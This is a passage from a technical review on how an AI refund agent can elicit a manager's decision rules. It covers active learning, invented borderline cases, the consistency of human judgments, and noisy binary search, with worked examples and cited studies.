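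With only twelve rules, one language model and a single figure for each combination, a few lucky questions could change the ranking on the easy rules. Choosing questions at random was never slower than the confirming strategy, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer confirming questions. It does show that choosing better questions can't make up for a model that never proposes the right rule. Chari and Pattanaik suggest starting with confirming questions and switching to informative ones when progress stalls, but they did not test this.

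*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) is a larger study of how language models choose their own questions in similar games. It gave 12 models three examples of a hidden category, such as animals, and let them test further examples. Models that mostly ran confirming tests, using examples they expected to fit, did worse. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests were confirming. However, the games encouraged guesses that were too narrow, such as "vertebrates" for "animals". Confirming tests can't expose that mistake, though they can expose a guess that is too broad.

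For the refund agent, a guess that is too broad is more dangerous than one that is too narrow, because it leads the agent to pay refunds it should not. The agent can discover this error by asking about refunds its current rule would allow, whereas asking about refunds outside the rule can show only that it is being too cautious.

Instructions can change how a model chooses its tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried two prompts that encouraged models to look beyond their current guess about a number rule. In the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among the five that answered directly, a prompt to try opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but a prompt to track two complementary rules lowered it to 13%.

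### Comparisons with random choice

Random choice also does well in much larger experiments. In tests on tabular data, *probly* found that nothing beat margin sampling with an ordinary neural network, and most more elaborate methods did no better than choosing at random. On photographs, groups of models did better than a single model with margin sampling, mainly because groups predict more accurately. Even with randomly chosen photographs, the groups matched the single model with margin sampling.

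Results with language models vary with the task:

- *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) describes choosing material for a large model to turn into training data for a smaller one. Random choice needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best selection methods. Simple uncertainty sampling did about as well as asking a language model to score the material, while two methods designed to choose varied data barely beat random choice.
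- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own responses, with other AI models judging which response was better. Active selection gave no consistent advantage and made each round take about 20 times as long. It did prevent one small model, Gemma-2B, from losing much of its general ability in some runs.
- *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) concerns choosing worked examples to help a model write database queries. When the methods first divided the pool into groups and drew from each, random choice scored 0.690 and choosing cases near a threshold scored 0.687 on domains outside the starting set.

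Oh and colleagues' result provides little evidence about borderline cases. Their method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, but then chose the pairs of responses with the greatest estimated difference in quality, whereas Zhao and Jun's methods choose pairs that are nearly tied. The extra computing time also matters less when a person supplies the labels, since a few seconds of calculation may save the manager a question that takes 30 seconds to answer.

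Some of the reported gains from selecting cases may come from comparing against an unlucky random sample. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for identifying species, reports that published results for random sampling differ by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings. It therefore recommends comparing against repeated random runs. It also warns that selection can do worse than random choice at the start, in large batches, or when the cases change between training and use.

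No method was best on all ten language tasks, and the results on tables and photographs came from learners that started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 at a time. A random batch that large contains many useful cases, but when a manager will answer only 30 questions, random selection is much less likely to find enough of them. If the agent can write out its hypotheses, it can calculate information gain exactly and weight it by how common each kind of request is. If it has only a trained classifier, margin sampling from a varied set of requests is a reasonable first choice.

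## Writing hypothetical cases for the user to judge

Margin sampling and information gain can only pick from refund requests that customers have made, and the most useful request may not be among them. Even if last quarter's 1,000 requests had been spread at random across the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, about 38% of the combinations would be missing. Real requests cluster around a few common situations, so in practice more would be missing.

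Real cases also can't show which of two conditions matters to the user if the conditions always occur together. Suppose that, in all past returns, every worn item came back after more than 30 days and every unworn item came back sooner. A manager who refuses worn items would then give the same answers about these returns as one who refuses late returns. Asking about a worn item returned after three days would distinguish the two rules, but no customer has made such a return, so the agent has to make up the case.

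Cases that people collect by hand can have the same kind of gap. *EDGEGEN* (2026) compares two sets of ten training scenarios, one curated by people and one generated by a program, for an agent that handles requests under a written policy. Most of the curated scenarios were requests the agent should approve, and none required it to check a user's claim before acting. Half of the generated scenarios were refusals or cases that needed such a check. Only the generated set led to instructions and code that made the agent verify claims before changing the database.

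### Searching between a yes and a no

The simplest way to invent a case is to start from one the user allows and one the user refuses. The boundary must cross the line between them, and binary search along that line finds where. If the manager allows $100 after 10 days and refuses $700 after 50 days, the agent asks about the midpoint, $400 after 30 days. If the manager refuses that, the agent asks about $250 after 20 days. Ten questions locate the crossing point to within 60 cents and one hour.

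Repeatedly halving the gap between two cases on opposite sides of the boundary finds one point on it. If n measurements describe each case and the boundary is flat, the learner needs n points to determine its position and slope. Baum and Lang used this method in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* to copy neural networks in which each internal unit draws one flat boundary. They found the first point by halving, moved a small distance away in various directions, searched back to the boundary each time, and solved the resulting equations. In five trials on networks with 200 inputs and 200 units, they found at least 197 of the boundaries, and the copies were right on at least 98% of new cases. On two smaller networks, ordinary training got stuck after 150 hours, while the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half.

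The oracle in these experiments was a computation that returned a result for any list of numbers the learner gave it. Invented cases work well when the answer comes from an experiment that accepts any input. The automaton learners that Kruger and colleagues tested on models of chip-making machines also made up their own sequences. The office agent could find the largest payment that a bank's test system accepts without a second signature in the same way, because the software applies its limit to $437.19 as exactly as to $400.

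One of Baum and Lang's tasks used the parity function, which indicates whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The function has no value for an input of one half, but the midpoint method needs such inputs, so Baum and Lang used a formula to extend the function to fractions. A human oracle, such as a manager asked about a refund with half a receipt, would have no such formula.

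### The handwritten-digit experiment

In 1992, Baum and Lang reported an experiment in which people, rather than a computation, answered the learner's queries. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes the experiment in detail and quotes their paper. The learner received images of two different handwritten digits, such as a 4 and a 7, and had to find a flat boundary to separate other examples of those digits.

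Baum and Lang built an interface in which the person used a mouse to move through the space of images and clicked on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability". A more direct version of the method would have flashed one midpoint image after another on a screen and asked the person to type the correct digit, but they thought people would make too many mistakes with that.

They compared the result with five other methods. Three were standard learning algorithms that used more labelled digits from the data set, and all three did better. A fourth placed the boundary at a random angle through the midpoint between the two starting images, and it did worse. The fifth used no human answers and placed the boundary through the same midpoint, at right angles to the line joining the images. It did better than the learner that used people's answers, so those answers had made the boundary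 worse.

Later papers usually describe the task differently from the passage Bary quotes. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the algorithm typically gave people a random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7 to label, and their responses were very inconsistent. In the passage Bary quotes, people looked for the edge themselves instead of labelling one image at a time. If that account is right, the experiment shows that people can't locate the edge between two digits precisely, but it is weaker evidence about how they would label a single blur.

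Baum and Lang concluded that people aren't capable of finding the boundary. Bary objects that scanning images for an edge is an unnatural task, and that the learner didn't use extra real examples. The first objection is reasonable, but the second can't explain why the learner did worse than the halfway boundary, which also used only two images.

This may be partly because the method magnifies small errors. Suppose the manager's limit is $400 for a return after 20 days and falls by $2 for each further day, reaching $320 at 60 days. The agent looks for the limit at 20 and 22 days, and each of the manager's answers is off by $10. If the answers are $410 and $386, the limit seems to fall by $12 a day, so the agent would refuse every refund at 60 days. If they are $390 and $406, the limit seems to rise, and the agent would pay up to $710 at 60 days. Asking about 0 and 60 days instead would keep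 the error within $10 everywhere in between.

According to Bary, the study led many researchers to conclude that membership queries were not useful in practice. The most common response was to select from real cases instead.

### Keeping invented cases close to real ones

In her earlier warning about simulated X-rays, Angluin said it is difficult to produce a complete, convincing case with exactly the features the learner wants to ask about. She suggested that questions about descriptions might work better. In a subset query, for example, the learner asks whether everything that fits a description, such as "refunds under $50 for unopened items", belongs to the concept. The user says yes or names an exception. The learner no longer has to produce a case, but the user has to think of every case that fits the description, and people often miss exceptions when they review rules.

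*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) proposed letting the learner ask only about real cases with small changes. A query is r-local if it differs from some real example in at most r conditions. With r = 0 the learner has only the real examples, and with r equal to the number of conditions it can ask about any case. In the paper's example, a doctor might see only gibberish in a medical record that a program invented from scratch, but could probably make sense of a real record with a few entries changed.

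If the manager allows a real refund but refuses a hypothetical one that differs only in lacking a receipt, the receipt matters. In theory, changing one condition at a time can make a rule much easier to learn. If a rule depends on whether an odd number of certain conditions hold, changing a condition reverses the answer exactly when that condition is relevant, so a learner with n conditions needs only n + 1 error-free answers. Awasthi and colleagues note that such rules are easy to learn from 1-local queries even with random errors, but notoriously hard to learn from noisy random examples.

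An agent that changes only one condition at a time will miss rules about combinations. If the manager refuses only items that are both worn and late, and the agent starts from a request that is neither, the manager will still approve every request that differs by one change. With ten conditions, 10 requests differ from the starting request in one condition, 55 differ in one or two, and 175 differ in up to three. Allowing more changes lets the agent cover more combinations, but it also gives the agent more questions to choose from and a greater chance of writing something odd.

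To prove their main guarantees, Awasthi and colleagues also assume that changing one condition never makes a case vastly rarer. Refund records can break that assumption. For a purchase on a website that takes only cards, changing "paid by card" to "paid in cash" produces a case that could not have happened.

Some rules need questions about cases far from any real one. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) presents evidence that finite automata are hard to learn from local queries, even when the learner may make a great many changes to each example. But Bary proves that 1-local queries can make rules in disjunctive normal form learnable under an assumption about the examples, while learning them without queries would be hard if decision trees are hard to learn. Bary also tested a related idea on a classifier that judges the sentiment of tweets. The classifier did better with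 fewer examples when people gave extra information along with each label, in a way that resembled 1-local queries.

### Finding a real case that resembles the invented one

The learner can also invent a case, find the closest real one and show that to the user. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for image concepts such as "healthy food". A language model writes descriptions of borderline images, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing. The system retrieves 50 to 100 real images for each description, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by visual similarity. When choosing which group to show next, it favours groups that have led to useful corrections and groups it has rarely shown.

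Wang and colleagues didn't rely on the language model's suggestions alone, because the model may miss what matters to a particular user and may describe images that don't exist or are hard to find. They also avoided ordinary uncertainty sampling, because a model that classifies images from a written definition can be very confident about an image that people find ambiguous.

The system was tested with non-experts in 18 90-minute sessions. Its F-measure was 7.5% higher than with a method that divided up the concept automatically, and more than 3% higher than when people worked out the definition by hand. The system also helps users break the concept into parts before they see any borderline images, so these comparisons don't show how much the images contributed.

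*Co-DETECT* (2025) starts from real texts instead of invented descriptions. One language model labels the texts and flags the difficult ones, and another combines them into general kinds of edge case. Its user study had ten participants, half of them co-authors. Seven of the ten already knew of some edge cases in their data, which is another reason to first ask users what they remember.

Asking about the real case closest to an invented one guarantees that the case is possible, but the agent loses control over its details. If the agent needs a judgment on a worn jacket returned after three days, the closest real request may be for a worn jacket returned after 40 days. If the user refuses that return, the agent can't tell whether the wear or the delay was the reason. This method works best with a large stock of cases, such as images from the web, and worst where there are few similar real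 cases, which is why the agent invented one.

A generative model can fill such gaps with new cases that resemble real ones. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Schumann and Rehbein that used a variational autoencoder to write training sentences. This model compresses each real example into a short list of numbers and learns to turn such lists back into examples. The learner can pick a list in a region where its classifier is uncertain and have the model turn it into a sentence. The result is more likely to make sense than an average of two images, but the learner can't easily choose which facts will change, so the model might alter the item, the price and the customer's excuse all at once.

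### GATE and its successors

Language models can change one fact in a case when instructed, and they can also write a whole scenario from scratch. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), with 388 participants. GPT-4 asked each participant questions for five minutes and then predicted that person's answers to new cases.

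The study covered three subjects: which online articles a person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 either wrote edge cases for the participant to judge, asked general yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. In all three subjects, Li and colleagues compared these methods with asking participants to write a short description of their own preferences. For articles, they also had 160,000 real news stories, so they could test two ways of choosing real stories for participants to label. One picked stories at random, and the other took them in turn from 15 groups of similar stories.

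The score was how much the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer changed after the questions. All three kinds of question produced a statistically significant improvement for articles and bread, but only edge cases did for email addresses. GATE beat the participants' own descriptions in six of ten comparisons of the final score, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the descriptions in every subject, but bread had too few participants to rule out chance.

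GATE's questions also did significantly better than labelling real articles. However, this doesn't show that invented borderline cases are better than real ones. The open-ended questions did particularly well there, and they involve no cases at all. The method that took stories from groups aimed for variety rather than closeness to the boundary. (In exploratory tests with simulated users, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between this method, random choice and uncertainty sampling.)

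A concrete case can be more useful than a description. In the email test, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The written descriptions slightly lowered GPT-4's score there, though that could be chance. Participants generally found judging examples or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description.

Some later work trains models to ask better questions. *STaR-GATE* (2024) trained a model on 500 everyday requests, with a language model answering its questions as people described in short profiles. The model gave better responses than it had before training. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, removed facts one at a time from profiles of film viewers and trained a model to ask for the missing facts,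 starting with general questions. Here too, simulated viewers answered the questions.

Simulated users are weak evidence about borderline cases. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's judgments about articles and email addresses well, but not their judgments about the ethics of stealing bread. A simulated user who answers from a complete profile also doesn't struggle to decide what they think, which is the main difficulty for a real person near the boundary.

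Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested their tool, Mocha, with 18 people. Mocha learns simple patterns from sentences the user has labelled. A language model then edits a labelled sentence so that it still fits the pattern, but the model would label it differently. In their example, if the current rule for a sandwich is "two slices of bread with meat in between", Mocha would show the user grilled cheese to judge. The screen shows unchanged words in grey and changed words in black, so the user can see the edit at once.

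The design draws on variation theory, an account of how people learn which features define a concept from sets of examples that vary along particular dimensions (*Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, 2024). The study found that Mocha significantly improved labelling efficiency and the model's learning. But Mocha only asks about cases where the pattern and the language model disagree, so it will miss a mistake that both make. It also suggests a label for the user to accept or reject. Baldridge and Palmer's newcomer did worse on uncertain clauses when the program suggested labels, so an agent that writes its own borderline cases should probably not show the user its guess.

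In *Botender* (2025), ninety people compared two sets of generated cases for testing a chatbot's instructions, including one set that aimed to provoke disagreement. They rated whether others might disagree about the bot's response and whether the case revealed a way to improve the instructions. Such ratings can identify cases worth discussing, but they don't measure whether a person would give the same verdict twice or whether a rule learned from the verdicts would be right.

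### What a fluent scenario leaves out

Written cases solve part of the problem in the digit experiment, because the user can tell what the case is about. But the user may still have no settled opinion about it. Angluin and colleagues cite research in cognitive psychology which found that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, and that applies to cases they can easily understand as well as to blurred ones.

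A person reading a scenario also has to fill in whatever it leaves out, and may not notice doing so, whereas a person looking at a blurred image of a digit sees every pixel that the learner will use. Suppose the manager refunds worn shoes only if they are faulty, and the agent asks whether it may refund $90 for a pair that the customer has worn. The question looks easy, unlike a blurred digit, and the manager imagines a split sole and says yes. If only one in five returns of worn shoes involves a fault, an agent that applies this answer to all worn shoes will pay four wrong refunds for every right one.

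Email addresses avoid most of this trouble because the user can see the whole case on the screen. That may be why invented cases worked for email addresses in GATE, though one significant result doesn't establish the reason. Invented details could still distract participants. One accepted an address but remarked that its "example.com" was a bit weird, although the question was meant to test something else.

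The scenarios about stealing bread left more for participants to interpret. One combined several facts, including that the loaf belonged to a large corporation that would not notice the loss. The participant replied that stealing to feed their family would probably be fine, but stealing to get back at the corporation would not. Participants could write as much as they liked, so GPT-4 learned that the motive mattered. A plain yes would not have shown this, or which of the facts had decided the answer.

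Starting from a real request with a full record and changing one fact leaves the user less to imagine. Adding every possible fact to an invented case isn't practical, since the list has no end and longer questions take longer to read. These local queries help with missing facts as well as with meaningless cases. They can't supply facts that the record never contained, such as how the shoes looked when the manager inspected them, so the user also needs a way to say what is missing.

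### A checklist for the refund agent

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the manager decides refunds mainly by price or by wear. It might ask, "Would you be happy to refund a good customer whose expensive jacket didn't work out?"

A repaired version starts from a real request: "Last month you let me refund $180 for a jacket with no faults that a customer returned unworn after 12 days with a receipt. Suppose the customer had worn it twice and everything else was the same. May I pay a refund like that without asking you? You can answer yes, no, or 'it depends'. If it depends, what does it depend on?"

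| Check | Original question | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agent's hypotheses predict different answers? | No. It gives neither the price nor the amount of wear. | Yes. Price predicts a yes and wear predicts a no. |
| Does it state the facts already known to matter? | No. "Didn't work out" could mean a fault or a change of mind. | Yes. It gives the price, wear, condition, delay and receipt. |
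| Could the case really happen? | Yes, but many different cases fit. | Yes. It differs from a real request in one fact. |
| Can the agent check those facts in a new request? | No. Its records don't say who is a "good customer". | Yes, if the returns desk records wear and faults. |
| Does it ask about the decision the agent has to make? | No. The manager may be happy to give the refund but still want to approve it. | Yes. It asks whether the agent may pay without asking. |
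| Is the wording neutral? | No. "Good customer" encourages a yes. | Mostly. Mentioning the earlier approval may encourage another yes. |
| Can the user say that a fact is missing? | Not explicitly. | Yes. |

If the manager replies that it depends on whether the tags are still attached, the agent shouldn't count the answer as a yes or a no. It should ask about the same jacket with the tags on and then with them off, and have the returns desk start recording whether tags are attached. Until it has that information, it should leave refunds for worn jackets to the manager.

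## Measuring how consistently a person judges borderline cases

Even a carefully written question about a worn jacket is of little use if the manager would answer it differently next week. Before building a rule on the manager's answers, the agent can check how often the manager gives the same answer when asked about the same case again.

Asking several managers would measure how much they disagree with each other, not how consistent each one is. If three of them allow a $90 refund for worn shoes and two refuse it, all five may be perfectly consistent but have different standards. The agent works for one manager, so it needs to know how often that manager judges the same case differently. Hampton and Passanisi's *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* cites earlier research in which people rated how typical various items were of a category. One person's ratings on two occasions correlated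 at about 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for two different people.

### Asking the same question twice

The agent chooses cases at different distances from the boundary, asks about each one, waits, and asks again in a different order. Test-retest agreement is the share of cases that get the same answer both times. A manager who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes the agreement look too high, so psychologists usually wait a week or a month. The agent can also disguise a repeated case by changing $400 to $402 or changing the customer's name.

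Measuring agreement well takes many repeats. If the manager gives the same answer on 16 of 20 cases, the observed agreement is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

Some agreement is due to chance. Suppose the manager allows 90% of the test cases each time. Even if the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

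κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. If the manager allowed half the cases, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80.

The agent should also check which way the answers changed. Random inconsistency turns a yes into a no about as often as the reverse. If at least nine of ten changed answers went the same way, the manager's standard has probably changed, because that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

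### How agreement depends on distance from the limit

A single agreement figure depends on the mix of cases, since nearly everyone is consistent about easy ones. A psychometric curve is more informative. It shows how the probability of a yes changes with a measured quantity, here the size of the refund. For a manager who never wavers, the probability drops from 100% at $400 to zero at $401. For a real manager it probably falls smoothly, and a common choice for such a curve is the logistic function:

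P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − L)/s))

Here x is the amount, L is the amount at which yes and no are equally likely, and the scale s determines how gradual the change is. If the two answers are independent, the chance that they match is P² + (1 − P)².

Suppose L is $400 and s is $20. At $420, the manager says yes 27% of the time and no 73%, so two answers match 0.27² + 0.73² = 61% of the time.

| Distance from the limit | Chance of the likelier answer | Chance of the same answer twice |
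|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% |
| $8 | 60% | 52% |
| $20 | 73% | 61% |
| $32 | 83% | 72% |
| $60 | 95% | 91% |
| $100 | 99% | 99% |

This is a problem for the ten-question refund search. After five questions, 32 possible limits remain, so the last five questions are always about amounts within $32 of the limit. In the earlier example, all five were within $8 of it, so half of the search relied on answers that were little better than chance.

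The search can go wrong even earlier, because this manager has a 31% chance of refusing $384 in question 3. If the manager refuses, the agent can't settle on any limit above $383. Overall, the search has only a 43% chance of ending between $384 and $415, and about a 2% chance of ending at exactly $400.

Égré's *Vague judgment* proposes that curves like this arise because people apply a word such as "expensive" by comparing a noisy mental impression of a magnitude with a personal standard. The manager can read "$400" exactly, but their sense of whether that is a lot for a coat may vary from day to day.

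### Experiments on category membership

In the classic study of everyday categories, *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

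Verheyen, White and Égré's *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* reports that 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed after a month. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first measures disagreement with a majority and the second measures disagreement between two answers. If 17% of answers are in the minority, two randomly chosen students would disagree on 17% to 29% of items, depending on how the minority answers are spread. The students therefore disagreed with each other more than with themselves, but much of the inconsistency was within individuals.

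Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found the smooth curve. The more typical an item was, the more likely the students were to say yes, and typicality explained about 86% of the variation after a correction for differences between the lists. There were exceptions, as students called tomatoes and olives fruit more often than their typicality predicted, and called whales fish less often. A refund agent that considers only price could find similar exceptions in a manager's decisions if the manager also cares about wear.

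A group's answers can form a smooth curve even if no individual's answers do. If every student had a sharp boundary, but each drew it in a different place, the share saying yes would still rise gradually. Hampton acknowledges that pooling the answers mixes disagreement between people with inconsistency within each person. He relies on McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding that individuals tended to change their minds about the same items that divided the group. An agent with one user can avoid the problem by fitting the curve to that user's answers alone.

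Verheyen and colleagues investigated why people change their answers when asked the same question again. The threshold may move, so that the manager allows $400 one week and only $380 the next. Or the criterion may change, so that the manager judges mainly by price one week and by wear the next. Sixty students judged 132 items, most of them borderline, and repeated the task about a month later. They changed 16% of their answers about ordinary categories, such as sports and tools, and 19% of their answers about categories defined by a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. All 60 students gave the same answer both times for only eight items, each a clear member of its category, such as a goldfish or a hammer.

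A statistical model then sorted each set of answers into one of two groups according to the criterion it seemed to follow. Someone who emphasizes competition in judging sports might include chess, while someone who emphasizes physical effort might include hiking. Between the two occasions, 73% of the students changed groups for at least one category. That figure is probably too high for categories in general, because Verheyen and colleagues chose categories for which people were already known to differ in their criteria.

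The refund agent can look for the same pattern. If the manager's price limit falls, some approvals become refusals, but no refusals become approvals. If the manager switches from judging by price to judging by wear, they may start refusing a $60 costume in terrible condition and approving an unworn $500 coat. Random inconsistency should rarely explain these changes, because both prices are far from the limit.

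Asking the manager which facts matter may not show how the manager decides cases. Hampton and Passanisi had people rate how typical items were of a category and how important its features were. Across five samples, people who rated the items alike were not especially likely to rate the features alike. The study used ratings rather than yes-or-no decisions, but the results suggest that a manager who says price matters most may not judge refunds mainly by price.

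Letting people say "unsure" may not make them more consistent either. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, asked 32 students to judge 150 statements, then judge them again a week later. Half had to answer true or false. The others were told to choose true or false only if they were 100% sure, and otherwise to say they were not.

| Kind of statement | Same answer, two options | Same answer, three options |
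|---|---|---|
| Membership of a category | 82% | 81% |
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |

Two answers are less likely to match by chance when there are three options, so Hampton and colleagues merged the options two at a time before calculating the second column. The students seem to have known which facts they were unsure of, but not which category judgments they would change. One explanation is that an "unsure" option replaces one blurred boundary with two, one between yes and unsure and another between unsure and no. With only 16 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The refund agent should still offer "it depends", but it shouldn't assume that this makes every plain yes stable.

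### Active learning with real annotators

Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, design a learner on the assumption that people make more mistakes on the cases a classifier is unsure about. They take this assumption from earlier work and don't measure it. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (April 2026) have data that can test it. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, they hired freelance workers to label 3,000 texts from each of three collections. Nine or ten workers labelled every text, and could decline if they were unsure. Their average accuracy, measured against the collections' own labels, was 74% for news topics, 79% for complaints about financial products and 56.5% for film genres.

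The researchers then ran eight selection methods on these labels. Two of them assigned texts to workers at random and differed only in how they chose the texts. The percentages below come from the average number of texts each method selected and the average number workers labelled correctly.

| Collection | Correct when texts were chosen at random | Correct when the classifier was most uncertain |
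|---|---|---|
| News | 71% | 66% |
| Complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Films | 57% | 50% |

Workers gave fewer correct labels to texts chosen by uncertainty sampling in all three collections. This supports the assumption that texts that are hard for a classifier are somewhat harder for people too, although the differences are modest and some may come from workers declining to answer. Many of the texts that are hard for a classifier are still not borderline for people.

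No method was best on every collection. Methods that collected several labels for the same text tended to beat those that looked for the single best worker. On the film plots, the most successful method labelled about four texts per round and got three right. The worst method labelled about 28 and got 13 right, so it added more wrong labels than correct ones to its training data.

Repeated labels did not always help, because on 89 of the news texts every worker's label differed from the official one. One text reported that currency traders had become gloomier about the dollar. Nine workers labelled it business and one labelled it sports, but the official label was world news. Many readers would agree with the nine, so some of the official labels may be wrong.

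Totakura and colleagues didn't ask any worker about the same text twice, so their study can't show how consistent each worker was. Even repeating questions wouldn't reveal an error that someone makes every time, such as a manager always reading "may I pay without asking?" as "should the customer get a refund?"

### Order and fatigue

A person's answer can also depend on the questions that came before it. Binary search is especially vulnerable because each answer determines the next amount. In the refund search, the manager refuses $408, $404, $402 and $401 in a row. They might refuse the last one out of habit, or another manager might allow it because it seems small next to the amounts they just refused. The first effect would lower the estimated limit and the second would raise it, but the agent wouldn't notice either because it asks about $401 only once.

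Verheyen and colleagues guarded against order effects by shuffling the categories and items separately for each student. The agent can mix its borderline questions with easy ones and ask about the same amount twice, once after clear approvals and once after clear refusals. If the manager approves more often in one of these positions over many such pairs, the order is affecting the answers. The easy questions take time, but they also show whether the manager is paying attention.

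Fatigue is harder to study. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that chooses annotators partly by their mood and tiredness. The system reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%. Such a system can therefore help if fatigue works this way, but the result isn't evidence about how tired people label. Totakura and colleagues give another reason for caution, because most methods stopped improving or got worse when they replaced the workers with machine learning models on the news texts.

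The agent could compare how often the manager's answers to repeated questions agree early and late in a session, but it would detect only a large change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 76%, it would need about 1,700 repeated questions in each half. With a budget of 30 questions, it makes more sense to keep sessions short and ask the borderline questions before the manager gets tired, with a few easy ones in between.

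### Error about a limit, or no sharp limit

There are two ways to interpret a manager who allows a $410 refund one week and refuses it the next. The first is that the manager has a definite limit and sometimes misjudges which side of it a refund falls on. In that case, more answers bring the agent's estimate closer to the limit, but slowly. If the scale of the curve above is known and the answers are independent, n answers close to the limit locate it with a standard error of about $40/√n. Sixteen answers give a standard error of $10, and reducing it to $1 takes 1,600. The ten-question search gives a limit to the nearest dollar, but ten answers from this manager are too few to support that precision.

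On the other reading, there is no sharp limit. McCloskey and Glucksberg drew this conclusion about everyday categories, and Verheyen and colleagues note that researchers now tend to treat such differences as permissible variation rather than mistakes. The $400 in the curve is then only the point above which the manager is more likely to refuse a refund than to allow it. Measuring that point more precisely wouldn't show that the manager objects to a refund of $401. A range describes this manager better. They allow refunds below $356, and refuse those above $444, more than 90% of the time, and the agent could leave everything in between to them.

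Repeating questions isn't enough to tell which of these readings is right, because both can produce the same curve. In their survey *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue that active learning usually ignores the difference. Most methods assume that each case has one true label and that the person supplies it without error. Even methods that ask for repeated labels generally treat disagreement as noise to remove. Gruber and colleagues want researchers to separate errors from plausible variation, but they report no experiment showing how much this would help.

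They do describe a study in which annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the labels were valid. The agent could adapt this by showing the manager their two verdicts on the $410 refund. If the manager says one was a slip, that supports the first reading. If they say either would be fine, that supports the second. They may also say they were thinking about the price the first time and the wear the second, which would give the agent a new condition to ask about. But people shown their own conflicting answers may invent a reason for them, so the agent should test any new condition on fresh cases before adding it to the rule.

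## Learning from wrong, missing and uncertain answers

Suppose the manager answers wrongly 20% of the time, whatever the amount, and the mistakes are independent. A ten-question search for the refund limit then gets ten correct answers in 11% of runs. If the agent asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, each majority answer is right 94% of the time and all ten are right 55% of the time, but the search takes 50 questions. Asking each question eleven times makes all ten right 89% of the time but takes 110 questions.

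Repeating each question and taking the majority answer is wasteful because a 3–2 majority counts the same as a 5–0 one. This method also never revisits earlier questions, so one wrong majority makes the search fail.

### Searching with probabilities

In probabilistic binary search, the agent gives every possible limit a probability, asks about the amount that splits the total probability in half, and updates the probabilities after each answer. With a 20% error rate, it multiplies the probability of each limit that agrees with the answer by 1.6 and that of every other limit by 0.4, so it never discards a limit completely.

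Take the earlier mistake that ordinary binary search could not undo, in which the limit is $400 and the manager carelessly allows $512.

| Question | Answer | Probability that the limit is below $512 |
|---|---|---|
| $512 | yes (wrong) | 20% |
| $704 | no | 32% |
| $584 | no | 51% |

The next question is about $500, so two truthful answers have brought the search back to the correct side of $512. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces the method to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrives. The average distance between the estimate and the true value shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

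Information theory shows how few questions could be enough. A yes-or-no answer that is always right carries at most one bit. If answers are wrong 20% of the time, that uncertainty removes 0.722 bits, leaving at most 0.278. Finding the right limit among 1,024 possibilities takes ten bits, so the agent needs about 10/0.278 = 36 questions. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that for large searches no reliable method can do much better on average, even when every position is equally likely at the start.

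The bound is a little low for a search this small. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a formula for Burnashev and Zigangirov's early version of the probabilistic method. The formula gives an average of 55 questions for a 90% chance of finding the limit, half as many as repetition needs.

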